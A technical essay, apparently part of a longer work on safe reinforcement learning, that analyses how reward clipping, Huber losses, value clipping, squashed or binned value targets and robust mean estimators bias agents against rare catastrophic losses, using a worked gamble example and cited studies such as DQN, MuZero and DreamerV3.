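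They therefore put safety outside the learned part of the system. The learned policy chooses a target speed, a position on the road and which vehicles to give way to. A planner that isn't learned turns these choices into a path, and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. Clipping the reward can't weaken these rules. But someone has to foresee each danger and write a rule for it, and the rules protect the car only as far as its sensors and predictions are accurate. The researchers tried the design on a difficult merging manoeuvre, in what they call a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

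A separate cost signal is less rigid. The agent receives a reward r and a cost c at each step, and the task is to

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process, the framework that OpenAI's *safety gym* recommends for research on safe exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with a collision penalty of −100, which enough reward elsewhere can outweigh.

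If the disaster in the test gamble has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, the risky action has an average reward of 0.999 and an expected cost of 0.001. With a cost limit of d = 0.0001, the agent may gamble on one choice in ten, and with d = 0.001 it may gamble every time. The agent no longer needs to know that the disaster loses 10,000, but whoever sets d does. If d is too high, a rare disaster may have no effect on the agent's choices. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses Safety Gymnasium benchmark tasks with a standard cost limit of 25, and an extra expected cost of 0.001 would make no practical difference under a limit that large.

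*TraCeS* (2025) points out that the framework also requires a cost for each combination of state and action, which researchers usually assume they know or take from a simulator. Even with these costs, a limit on the average may not be strict enough. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods of this kind still leave unsafe states too likely for driving, and adds a short-term constraint to the usual long-term one.

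### Clipping a cost signal

Many cost signals are already small. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) defines a cost that is either 0 or 1, which clipping to [−1, 1] leaves unchanged. If there is only one kind of disaster, clipping does not weaken the constraint.

The size of the loss can return through the training algorithm, however. A common way to enforce the limit is to train on r − λc and raise the multiplier λ for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. In the test gamble, the risky action stops being attractive when

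0.999 − 0.001λ = 0.5

which gives λ = 499, the same break-even loss as before. The algorithm has found the necessary penalty by itself. If the program then clips r − λc to [−1, 1], the disaster counts as −1 however high λ climbs, and the agent keeps gambling. To avoid this, the program can estimate rewards and costs separately and apply λ afterwards, without clipping the result.

Even the correct λ may not determine what the agent does. When λ is exactly 499, the agent gets the same average score whether it gambles always, never or one time in ten. Massiani and colleagues show more generally that when the limit allows some risk, a penalty can make the right policy optimal without ruling out unsafe policies that score equally well.

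Clipping is more harmful when costs reflect severity. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes costs that grow as the agent moves deeper into a hazardous region, as well as all-or-nothing costs. Suppose a scratch costs 1, a fatal crash costs 1,000 and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. A policy that causes a scratch in 40% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.4 and meets the limit. One that causes a fatal crash in 10% of episodes has an expected cost of 100 and fails. Clipping costs at 1 lowers the second policy's expected cost to 0.1, so it passes and looks safer than the first.

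A single cost of 0 or 1 that covers both scratches and fatal crashes has the same flaw even without clipping. The designer can instead give each kind of disaster its own cost signal and its own limit, such as 0.5 for scratches and one in a million for fatal crashes. Each of these costs is 0 or 1, so clipping doesn't change them, but the designer has to sort the disasters by severity before training and decide how often each may happen.

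## The Huber loss and clipped errors

Even if the reward gives a disaster its full size, the loss function can remove most of its effect. Many programs that train value networks use the Huber loss instead of squared error. For an error e, the target minus the current estimate, and a threshold κ, the loss is

½e² if |e| ≤ κ

κ|e| − ½κ² if |e| > κ

The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Its derivative is the error itself up to the threshold and ±κ beyond it, so a gradient step on the Huber loss is a TD(0) update with a clipped error:

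V(s) ← V(s) + α clip(r + γV(s′) − V(s), −κ, κ)

DQN programs commonly set κ = 1. Recent work still trains DQNs with the Huber loss. For example, *Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Data-Driven Estimation of Spectral Properties of Stochastic Koopman Semigroups* (2025) uses it to make a DQN more robust to outliers early in exploration, and also clips the gradients.

With κ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, a disaster in the test gamble lowers the estimate by 0.01 under the Huber loss and by about 100 under squared error. The Huber estimate therefore fluctuates much less, but around the wrong value.

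### The Huber mean

The estimate stops drifting when the clipped errors average zero:

E[clip(Y − V, −κ, κ)] = 0

The solution is the Huber mean of Y. In the test gamble, an ordinary payoff gives an error of 1 − V, which is below the threshold, and a disaster gives −κ. With p for the probability of disaster, the two balance when

(1 − p)(1 − V) = pκ, so V = 1 − κp/(1 − p)

| Threshold κ | Estimate for the risky action | Choice |
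|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | Risky |
| 100 | 0.900 | Risky |
| 499.5 | 0.500 | Tie |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | Safe |
| 5,000 | −4.005 | Safe |
| 9,991 or more | −9.001 (the true mean) | Safe |

The tie at 499.5 matches the break-even loss of 499 found earlier, because a payoff of −499 is 499.5 below an estimate of 0.5. For a one-in-a-million disaster, κ would have to exceed about 500,000.

A threshold that is high enough for one choice may be too low for another. If the safe action gave a reward of −1 instead of 0.5, it would still be far better on average than the gamble. But an agent with κ = 1,000 would choose the gamble, because it would value the gamble at −0.001 and the safe action at −1.

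The size of the disaster does not appear in the formula. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) proves the general version, that if two distributions agree everywhere within κ of the Huber mean of one of them, they have the same Huber mean. The agent can learn that something bad happens once in a thousand tries, but its estimate is the same whether the loss is 10,000 or a billion. Taggart also shows that the Huber mean approaches the median as κ shrinks to zero and the mean as κ grows. Neural networks trained with this kind of loss learn the same statistics. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2023) uses this to predict house prices with an asymmetric version of the loss.

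Taggart's work also describes a decision for which the Huber mean is the right guide. An investor can pay a fixed price for an uncertain payoff, under a contract that caps both the profit and the loss. If the caps are equal and taxes treat profits and losses alike, the investor should pay whenever the Huber mean is above the price. An agent trained with the Huber loss therefore chooses as if its losses were capped at κ.

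Large errors are sometimes about equally bad. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology scores temperature forecasts with a threshold of 3°C, because an error of 9°C does little more harm to its reputation than one of 8°C. In reinforcement learning, people usually choose the Huber loss to stabilise training, and it limits the penalty for large errors as a side effect.

The effect of the threshold also depends on the units of the reward. Linear rescaling preserves the ranking of actions under squared error, but with a Huber loss it changes which statistic the agent learns. If the program divides rewards by 316, the standard deviation of the risky payoff, then κ = 1 corresponds to 316 in the original units. The estimate becomes 0.68, and the agent still gambles. Dividing by 1,000 would make it choose the safe action.

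If rewards are already clipped to [−1, 1], the Huber loss changes the gamble's estimated value very little. The clipped reward has a mean of 0.998 and a Huber mean of 0.999 at κ = 1.

### The attitude to risk in a clipped error

In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) study a more general rule, in which the agent applies a function u to the TD error before updating its estimate. If u(x) = x, this is ordinary learning. A concave u, which bends downward, makes the agent averse to risk, and a convex u makes it seek risk. Error clipping is the case u(x) = clip(x, −κ, κ), ignoring for now that this function is flat beyond ±κ.

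The clip function levels off in both directions, so it is concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones. This makes the agent cautious about gains and risk-seeking about losses. With the signs in the test gamble reversed, an action gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.999 and +10,000 with probability 0.001. The mean reward is +9.001, but the Huber mean at κ = 1 is −0.999, so the agent would choose a certain reward of zero instead.

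Shen and colleagues translate such distortions into a subjective probability, the probability at which an ordinary average would give the agent's estimate. For the disaster in the test gamble at κ = 1, it is

(1 − 0.999) / 10,001 ≈ 0.0000001

The agent behaves as if the disaster happened once in ten million tries instead of once in a thousand. Shen and colleagues plotted subjective probabilities for a smooth curve that also flattens on both sides, and found that it too underweights low probabilities and overweights high ones.

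The Huber loss pulls the estimate towards the more common outcome, even when that outcome is the disaster. If the disaster had a probability of 0.6, the Huber mean at κ = 1 would be about −9,999, compared with a true mean of about −6,000. The agent would then almost ignore its 40% chance of escaping.

People may learn in a similar way. Shen and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to play a stock-market game and fitted a curve to each person's choices. Most volunteers were risk-averse for positive TD errors and risk-seeking for negative ones. Applying the curve to the TD error explained the choices much better than applying it to the reward: compared with ordinary Q-learning, a standard measure of fit improved by 500 points in the first case and 23 in the second. (Q-learning is the version of temporal-difference learning that DQN uses, in which the target includes the value of the best next action.)

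Shen and colleagues also prove that Q-learning with such a curve converges to a unique set of values if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof requires the slope of u to stay above some positive number everywhere. A hard clip violates this condition because its slope is zero beyond κ. For tasks with many steps, the theorem therefore does not show that clipped Q-learning converges, or that it has only one set of values to converge to.

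Even in a single step, the solution may not be unique. If an action pays +1 half the time and −10,000 half the time, then at κ = 1 the clipped errors average zero for every estimate from −9,999 to 0. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) shows that switching to a Huber loss also does not guarantee a unique value function when agents are trained to maximise a quantile of the return. Hau and colleagues let the update keep growing slowly beyond the threshold, which makes its slope positive everywhere and allows them to extend Shen and colleagues' proof. In their experiments the estimates also converged without this slope, so the lack of a proof does not mean that training fails in practice.

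A slope beyond the threshold also lets the size of the disaster affect the estimate again, although a proof of convergence does not require the effect to be large. With κ = 1 and a slope of 0.001 beyond the threshold, the estimate for the risky action is 0.989, and the agent still chooses it. The slope has to be about 0.05 before the agent chooses correctly.

### How the bias spreads to other states

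When the agent learns from the estimated value of the next state, each estimate becomes a Huber mean of a reward plus another estimate, which may itself be biased. If the agent has to take the risky action at every step and the task continues after a disaster, the true value at γ = 0.99 is −9.001/0.01, or about −900. With errors clipped at κ = 1, the estimate settles at 0.999/0.01, or about +100. The estimate is therefore about 1,000 points too high, compared with a bias of 10 points for a single step.

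The value estimate for a state that leads to one such gamble has part of the same bias. If the gamble is 100 steps ahead and the agent is certain to reach it, discounting reduces the error from 10 points to 3.7.

Error clipping also differs from reward clipping when a loss is spread over time. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 1 as before, but once in a thousand tries it instead breaks a machine, which brings a reward of −1 on each of the next 10,000 steps. Reward clipping leaves all these rewards unchanged, so without discounting the agent can learn the action's correct value of −9.001. With error clipping, the agent can still learn that a broken machine is worth −10,000, because the rewards are certain once it has broken. But when it breaks, the value falls from about 1 to −10,000 in a single step, and the program clips the resulting TD error of about −10,001 to −κ. At κ = 1, the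 agent again values the risky action at 0.999.

Spreading out the payments therefore does not help if the agent learns about the whole loss at once. Warnings help only if each one changes the expected return by a small enough amount. Suppose the machine breaks only after two warnings, and each of these three events has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has occurred, so the overall probability of a breakdown is still 0.001. Just before the breakdown, the estimate is 1 − κ/9, because the final drop is clipped. The two earlier stages average this estimate correctly, but it is already too high, so the estimate at the start is 1 − κ/900. The agent needs a threshold of 450 instead of 499.5 to make the right choice. The bias disappears if no step produces a TD error larger than κ.

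When a disaster is certain, the Huber loss delays learning but causes no lasting bias. With κ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, an estimate that starts at zero needs about a million updates to reach −10,000 if the whole penalty arrives in one step.

### Averaging before clipping

Patterson and colleagues point out that the DQN update does not minimise any known loss function over a whole task, because its targets depend on the network's own changing estimates. They call the point at which it settles an open question. Their alternative reverses the order of two operations. DQN applies the Huber function to each TD error and then averages. Their Huber Bellman error first averages the TD errors in each state and then applies the Huber function:

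DQN: average of Huber(TD error)

Huber Bellman error: Huber(average TD error)

In the test gamble, the average TD error is −9.001 − V. The Huber function of this average is smallest when the average is zero, so the estimate V is −9.001 whatever the threshold. If every state has its own estimate, the agent learns the true means, and the Huber function does not change the solution.

The Huber Bellman error does change the estimates when a network cannot give each state the right value and has to divide its errors among them. Suppose 1,000 equally common states look identical to the network. The return is always 1 in 999 of them and always −10,000 in the other. Squared error gives all of them the estimate −9.001, while the Huber Bellman error at κ = 1 gives them 0.999. This is the same as the test gamble, except that the disaster now depends on which state the agent is in rather than on luck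 within a state.

The practical version of the method can avoid this result. An agent rarely sees enough outcomes from one state to average them directly, so Patterson and colleagues train a second function to predict the average TD error and then clip its output. They prove that if this second function can distinguish only the states that the value function can, the solution is the same as for ordinary TD learning with a squared error. In the example, such a function would also treat the 1,000 states as one, and the estimate would be −9.001. A second function that could distinguish more states might give a different solution.

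Patterson and colleagues compared the solutions on several small prediction problems with known values. One problem gave the agent a 1% chance of ending immediately with a reward of −1,000 and otherwise sent it on a random walk through 49 states. The value function had only five features to represent the 49 states. On this problem, the Huber Bellman error gave slightly more accurate values than squared error. On a two-state problem in which the network could not distinguish the states, the squared version's error was about 20 times as large as the Huber version's. Squared error was slightly better on simple random walks without outliers.

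The result for the −1,000 problem is an average over all states, but the large loss can occur only in the start state. A method could therefore score well by predicting the random walk accurately while underestimating the danger at the start.

Most solutions improved when Patterson and colleagues restricted the second function to the same features as the value function. They conclude that the Huber function mainly helps during training and matters less for the final solution.

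They then built an agent called QRC-Huber and tested it on five control tasks, with 100 runs per task. It was among the best agents on every task. DQN was far worse on four of the five, even though its settings were chosen from 120 combinations and QRC-Huber's from only six. QRC-Huber was expected to beat QRC, the squared-error version, on the Cliff World grid because the researchers had designed that task to be hard for squared errors. On MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, the average scaled scores were 0.53 for QRC-Huber, 0.47 for QRC and 0.36 for DQN. The largest reward in those games is 1, so they don't test large losses.

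QRC-Huber uses the ordinary, unclipped TD error in the main part of its update and clips only a correction that depends on the value of the next state. If the episode ends, there is no next state, so the correction is zero. In the test gamble, QRC-Huber would therefore learn the right average, but with all the noise of an ordinary TD update.

### Clipping gradients and value estimates

For one sample with a squared loss, a limit of λ on the length of the gradient is equivalent to an error threshold of

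κ = λ / (length of the value gradient)

This threshold differs between states and changes during training.

Programs usually sum or average the gradients of a whole batch before clipping, which can make clipping much less harmful. Suppose the agent learns a single number from batches of 32 risky payoffs. About 3% of the batches contain a disaster. Such a batch has an average error of about −300, which is clipped to −λ. The agent makes the right choice if λ is above about 15. If each error were clipped separately, the limit would have to be 499.5.

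Larger batches help still more. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten disasters, and its average error almost always has the right sign. Even a very small λ leads to the right choice, though learning may be slow. No batch size corrects the bias of the Huber loss, because the program clips each error before averaging them.

Clipping the length of a batch's gradient preserves its direction. The 2025 DQN program mentioned above instead limits each component of the gradient to the range −100 to 100. This can change the direction as well, because it shrinks some components and leaves others unchanged.

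A threshold that changes during training can remove the bias. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) analyses TD learning with such a limit on the gradient. With a linear value function, the estimation error can become arbitrarily small, even if the rewards have infinite variance. In the test gamble, a rising limit on single errors would stop causing any bias once it passed 9,991. Until then the agent could still prefer the risky action, so the speed of the rise would matter.

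Bounded updates have a clear advantage when the noise is symmetric. Rowland and colleagues compared ordinary TD learning with a quantile method, whose individual updates are bounded, on rewards with infinite variance. The quantile method had substantially lower errors. Large positive and negative surprises were equally likely in this test, so limiting both did not move the centre. The same reasoning does not apply to a rare disaster, because there is no equally large gain to balance it.

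Many PPO programs also clip the value estimate. If G is the target return and V_old is the estimate at the start of a round of updates, the usual loss is

max( (V − G)², (V_old + clip(V − V_old, −ε, ε) − G)² )

Once V has moved by ε toward the target, the second term is larger and no longer depends on V, so that sample stops changing the estimate. G still includes the disaster at full size, but the disaster can move its own estimate by only about ε per round. At ε = 0.2, moving the estimate from 1 to −9 takes at least about 50 rounds.

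The estimate can still reach the true mean when batches are large, because disasters appear in every round and keep lowering it. With small batches, the size of a disaster hardly matters if the optimiser reaches the clipping limit in every round, a weakness that value clipping shares with PPO's ratio clip.

### Huber loss or squared error in practice

If the Huber loss produced much better agents, its bias might be an acceptable price. The evidence for such a benefit is mixed.

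In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) compared the two losses in DQN agents on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Squared error with the Adam optimiser was the best combination, and did far better than the standard combination of the Huber loss with RMSProp, an older optimiser. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to be better than squared error, which may explain why DQN's designers chose it. On smaller tasks, all run with Adam, squared error was much better in every environment. Obando-Ceron and Castro note that most Atari experiments already clip rewards, which removes many of the outliers that the Huber loss is supposed to handle.

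*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) did not reproduce the advantage of squared error for Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. Its experiments used different settings, including larger batches and a higher learning rate, so which loss works better may depend on the rest of the training setup.

The evidence against the Huber loss is more consistent for PPO-style agents that control simulated robots. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents to study over 50 design choices. They varied related settings at random and compared the scores achievable with modest tuning. The Huber loss performed worse than squared error in all five environments, whatever the threshold. PPO's value clipping also reduced performance at every threshold. Gradient clipping gave a small improvement,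 and its exact limit made little difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend using neither the Huber loss nor value clipping.

These experiments measured average scores on standard benchmarks, where rare, very large losses matter little. They weaken the case for using the Huber loss routinely, but they do not measure how much harm it does when a disaster is possible. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) comes closer to that question by comparing the Huber loss with squared error for a robot that pushes and grasps objects. The researchers suspect that squared error suits the task better because training should be sensitive to outliers.

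Recent theoretical work gives a different reason to move away from squared error. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mean absolute error of the predictions is a better guide than their mean squared error to how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. This does not mean that an agent should learn medians. The losses they favour are forms of cross-entropy, which are usually used for classification. If the program rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, the binary version for a prediction y and a return Y is

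−Y log y − (1 − Y) log(1 − y)

The average cross-entropy loss depends on Y only through its mean and is smallest when y equals that mean, so the agent can still learn −9.001 for the risky action as long as the range used for rescaling extends down to −10,000. In experiments with linear value functions, Ayoub and colleagues found that algorithms using cross-entropy losses could outperform those using squared error.

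## Compressed value targets and fixed value ranges

A program can also leave the rewards and the loss function alone and compress the numbers that the value network has to predict. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, proposed this as a replacement for reward clipping. They pass every target through the squashing function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is a small positive constant. At ε = 0.001, a return of 1 becomes 0.415 and a return of −10,000 becomes −109. The function always increases, so it keeps returns in order, and the agent can undo it with the inverse h⁻¹. When a target includes the value of the next state, the program converts that value back to ordinary units, adds the reward and squashes the sum:

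target = h( r + γ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)) )

Here Q(s′, a′) is the squashed value of the best next action. In an experiment on six Atari games, training without the squashing function remained stable but gave much lower scores. Replacing the function with Pop-Art also made the agent much worse.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience, compresses large numbers further. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a symmetric logarithm:

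symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1)

DreamerV3's symlog transform turns a target of −10,000 into −9.2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which introduced DreamerV3, argues that squared errors on large targets can make training diverge, that absolute and Huber losses slow learning, and that rescaling by running statistics keeps changing the network's targets. DreamerV3 remains in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares it with two related agents, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists symlog targets among the design choices that stabilise its training.

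### The average of squashed returns

Each target comes from one sampled outcome. A network trained on squashed targets with squared error therefore learns the average of h(R), where R is the return, and converting this average back gives

h⁻¹( E[h(R)] )

This is a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent values as much as the gamble. It equals the mean when the outcome is certain, but generally not otherwise. Converting back would give the exact mean if the agent averaged the returns before squashing them, but it can't do this directly because it sees only one outcome at a time.

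The table applies each function to the test gamble. The last column gives the loss at which the agent would switch to the safe action, with the probability of disaster fixed at 0.001.

| Function | Risky action, average squashed value | Safe action, squashed value | Certainty equivalent of the risky action | Loss needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.001 | 0.5 | −9.001 | 499 |
| h with ε = 0.01 | 0.225 | 0.230 | 0.49 | about 9,700 |
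| h with ε = 0.001 | 0.306 | 0.225 | 0.70 | about 27,000 |
| symlog | 0.683 | 0.405 | 0.98 | more than 10¹²⁴ |

A compressed loss, unlike a clipped reward, keeps growing with the size of the disaster. A large enough disaster would therefore change the agent's choice, but with the symmetric logarithm, no realistic disaster is large enough.

At ε = 0.01 the agent prefers the safe action by only 0.005. If the disaster were ten times rarer and ten times larger, its expected loss would be the same, but the risky action's average squashed value would rise to 0.293 and the agent would choose it. This happens because the square-root term contributes less to the average when the same expected loss is concentrated in a rarer event, while the contribution of the linear term εz stays the same. Pohlen and colleagues added the linear term to limit the slope of the inverse, but at ε = 0.01 it also supplies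 half of the disaster's squashed size.

The result also depends on the units of the reward, because h is nearly linear near zero. If the program divides all rewards by 1,000 before squashing with ε = 0.001, the certainty equivalent is about −3.65 in the original units and the agent chooses the safe option.

Early warnings don't help an agent with compressed value targets, although they helped one with clipped errors. Without discounting or intermediate rewards, the squashed value at each stage is the average of the squashed values at the next. The estimate at the start is therefore 0.70 whether a breakdown follows two warnings or comes without notice. Spreading the loss over 10,000 steps doesn't change the estimate either, because the agent squashes the value of the whole future.

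### When the disaster takes away future gains

Squashing can also make an agent too cautious. Both h and symlog get flatter farther from zero, so an agent trained with them tends to favor gambles among losses and avoid them among gains. Suppose an agent expects another 10,000 points, and an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the episode with no further points. The expected loss is 10 points, but the agent treats the action as equivalent to a certain loss of about 18 points under h with ε = 0.001, or about 92 under symlog.

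The direction of the error therefore depends on how the task represents a disaster. An agent will give a crash too much weight if crashing loses it future rewards, but usually too little if the crash brings a large penalty and leaves it with a negative return.

### What the proofs cover

Pohlen and colleagues prove that, in problems without randomness, the learned values converge to h applied to the true values. In these problems, any strictly increasing h leaves the best policy unchanged, however strongly it compresses the values.

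The Atari game Asterix offers some practical support. Its score counter resets at 1,000,000, so the best policy is to stop scoring just before that. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the agent MuZero, lists average scores of 998,425 for MuZero and 999,153 for R2D2. Both agents use h with ε = 0.001. Averages so close to the limit suggest that both agents learned to stop in time. But the reset is certain once the score reaches the limit, so this is the kind of disaster that squashing handles well.

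The guarantee for random problems is much weaker. Pohlen and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution if

γ < ε / (½ + ε)

The argument requires a discount factor below about 0.02 when ε = 0.01, but they trained with 0.999. They also note that the solution may differ from h applied to the true values. Dann and Thangarajah point out that the argument gives no guarantee for a logarithm, because the slope of the logarithm's inverse has no upper limit.

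Pohlen and colleagues' own agent would lose the narrow margin in the table, because it applies a Huber loss with κ = 1 to the squashed errors. The disaster, at −199 in squashed units, moves the estimate for the risky action no more than an error of −1 would, and that estimate settles at about 0.997.

R2D2, which Kapturowski and colleagues introduced in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, outscored the human benchmark in 52 of 57 Atari games, and its successor Agent57 did so in all of them. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, define their update in a way that would preserve the mean, with the average inside the squashing function:

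h( E[sampled return] )

Training, however, squashes each sampled return and then minimises the squared error. The network therefore learns E[h(sampled return)], which gives the risky action a value of 0.70. The two formulas agree if nothing is random, which may be why the difference matters little in most Atari games.

### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, used logarithmic targets to make the differences between good and bad actions similar in size across states, which helps agents with low discount factors. When returns are random, the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average, so an agent that averages logarithmic targets underestimates positive returns. Their method uses logarithmic targets but still learns the mean.

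Their correction splits each update into two steps. Let V be the current estimate in ordinary units, U the new target, and f the logarithmic function. The program first moves part of the way towards the target in ordinary units:

Û = V + β_reg (U − V)

The agent then moves the stored logarithmic value part of the way towards f(Û), using a separate step size β_log. If β_reg is small, Û is close to V, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over that distance, so most of the averaging happens in ordinary units. Because logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, the agent learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the loss estimate from the gain estimate.

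Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true optimal values if β_reg falls to zero and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions for Q-learning. In their Atari experiments, they kept β_reg fixed at 0.1. With that value, their other settings and a small β_log, the estimated loss from the disaster in the test gamble settles at about 0.002 instead of 10, so the agent gambles. It would choose correctly only if β_reg were below about 0.005.

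### Predicting probabilities over bins

Some value networks output a probability for each of a fixed set of bins instead of a single number, and are trained with a cross-entropy loss. MuZero has a bin at every whole number from −300 to 300 in squashed units. It represents a target of 3.7 as a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4, so that the weighted sum of the bin positions is 3.7.

Over many samples, the network learns the average weight on each bin. If the bins have positions in ordinary units, the sum of those positions, weighted by these averages, is the true mean. The update is also bounded, because the gradient for each output is the difference between a predicted probability and a target weight, which can't exceed 1. A loss of 10,000 therefore can't cause an enormous update, but it still has its full effect on the mean.

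MuZero loses this advantage because it averages over bins in squashed units before inverting h. Its search uses ordinary units, but its model predicts a single reward for each action, and that prediction is already 0.70 for the risky action.

The first version of DreamerV3 works the same way with symlog. It has 255 evenly spaced bins from −20 to 20 in symlog units and averages their positions before converting back to ordinary units, which gives the risky action a value of 0.98. In a later revision, Hafner and colleagues convert the bin positions to ordinary units before averaging, so the bins are exponentially spaced. This version gives the risky action a value of −9.001.

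The mean then depends on very small probabilities. If the network predicts a disaster probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, its estimate is about −4, which is still low enough for the agent to choose correctly. For a one-in-a-million disaster with a penalty of 10 million points, a probability error of one in a million changes the estimate by 10 points.

DreamerV3's policy network learns from imagined returns in ordinary units, so squashed values don't affect it as directly as they affect an agent that picks the action with the highest value. If the learned model predicts the disaster as a separate outcome within the 16 imagined steps, the penalty can reach the policy at nearly full size. Penalties from disasters further ahead reach the policy only through the value network. DreamerV3 also divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles when that distance is above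 1. A one-in-a-thousand disaster hardly affects these percentiles, so its penalty stays the same size relative to ordinary returns.

### Returns outside the range

Bins cover a limited range, and a program normally counts a return below the range as if it lay at the lower edge. C51, an agent that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, has 51 bins from −10 to 10. With that range and unclipped rewards, the risky action has a value of

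0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.989

so the agent gambles. For the estimate to fall below 0.5, the range would have to extend below −499, the same floor that reward clipping needs.

A limit on values can remove losses that reward clipping would leave unchanged. If a broken machine gives a reward of −1 on each of 10,000 steps, reward clipping changes nothing, but a network with a minimum value of −10 can't represent the total. Even with rewards clipped to [−1, 1], discounted returns at γ = 0.99 can reach 100 in either direction, ten times the limits of C51's range of [−10, 10].

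For each range there is a probability below which no disaster, however large, can make the agent prefer the safe action:

| Value network | Lowest value in ordinary units | Units of the average | Rarest disaster that can change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | −10 | Ordinary | 1 in 22 |
| PPO with bins, unclipped Atari rewards | −15,000 | Ordinary | 1 in 30,000 |
| MuZero | about −58,700 | Squashed | about 1 in 1,600 |
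| DreamerV3, first version | about −485 million | Symlog | about 1 in 72 |
| DreamerV3, later revision | about −485 million | Ordinary | about 1 in 970 million |

The two versions of DreamerV3 have the same range, so the difference between them comes entirely from the order in which they average and convert.

The PPO row comes from Sullivan and colleagues, who chose ranges wide enough for the values seen during training. The value of a disaster that has not yet happened may lie outside such a range. Widening the range reduces precision if the number of bins stays the same. With 255 bins from −15,000 to 15,000, neighbouring bins are about 118 points apart, so changing a payoff from 0.5 to 1 shifts only 0.4% of the probability from one bin to the next. Sullivan and colleagues found that very wide ranges hurt learning in Breakout, while a range of only −1 to 1 reduced the score slightly. An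 agent can therefore score well on a benchmark even when its network can't represent most of the returns.

Farebrother and colleagues' *Stop Regressing* (2024) argued for classification losses in value learning more generally. Their preferred variant spreads each target over several neighbouring bins in a bell curve. Because the curve is symmetric, this hardly changes the average for returns well inside the range. However, a designer still has to decide in advance how bad the worst return can be.

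## Statistical estimators that resist outliers

Unlike a fixed clipping interval or range of bins, the limits in some statistical estimators loosen as data accumulate, so the estimate still approaches the true mean. Statisticians call these estimators robust, but people use that word for two different aims.

Some robust methods aim to estimate the mean accurately from few samples when the distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. All the samples are genuine in this case, so even a reward of −10,000 should eventually count in full. Other robust methods aim to ignore samples that a fault or an attacker has corrupted, and if the −10,000 is one of these, it should never count.

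### Three estimators of the mean

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown payoffs and has no states to keep track of. The test gamble, played many times, is one such problem. The paper replaces the ordinary average of each action's payoffs with one of three estimators. Below, n is the number of samples, δ is the accepted probability of a large error, and L = ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 for δ = 0.01. The formulas assume the payoffs have finite variance σ².

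The truncated mean is an average in which sample number t counts as zero if its size exceeds

B_t = √(ut/L)

where u is an upper bound on the mean squared payoff.

The median of means divides the samples into about 8L blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages.

Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that the ordinary mean is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y sum to zero. It compresses the differences first and solves

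Σ ψ( a(Xᵢ − y) ) = 0

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the mirror image for negative x. The scale a is roughly √(2L/(nσ²)). Near zero, ψ is almost a straight line. As n grows and a shrinks, larger and larger differences therefore count almost in full.

For the truncated mean, Bubeck and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

estimate ≤ true mean + 4√(uL/n)

The other two estimators have guarantees of the same form, with σ² in place of u. For the ordinary mean, the best general bound on the error is about σ/√(nδ). Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes this bound ten times as wide but widens the bound for the truncated mean by only 41%.

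The table shows how many tries of the risky action each guarantee needs to put the estimate below 0.5 with the stated probability. The constants for the last two rows come from a survey by Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

| Estimator | Tries for 99% | Tries for 99.99% | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 111,000 | 11 million | Nothing |
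| Truncated mean | 82,000 | 163,000 | Bound on the mean squared payoff |
| Median of means | 164,000 | 328,000 | Nothing |
| Catoni's estimator | 12,000 | 22,000 | Bound on the variance |

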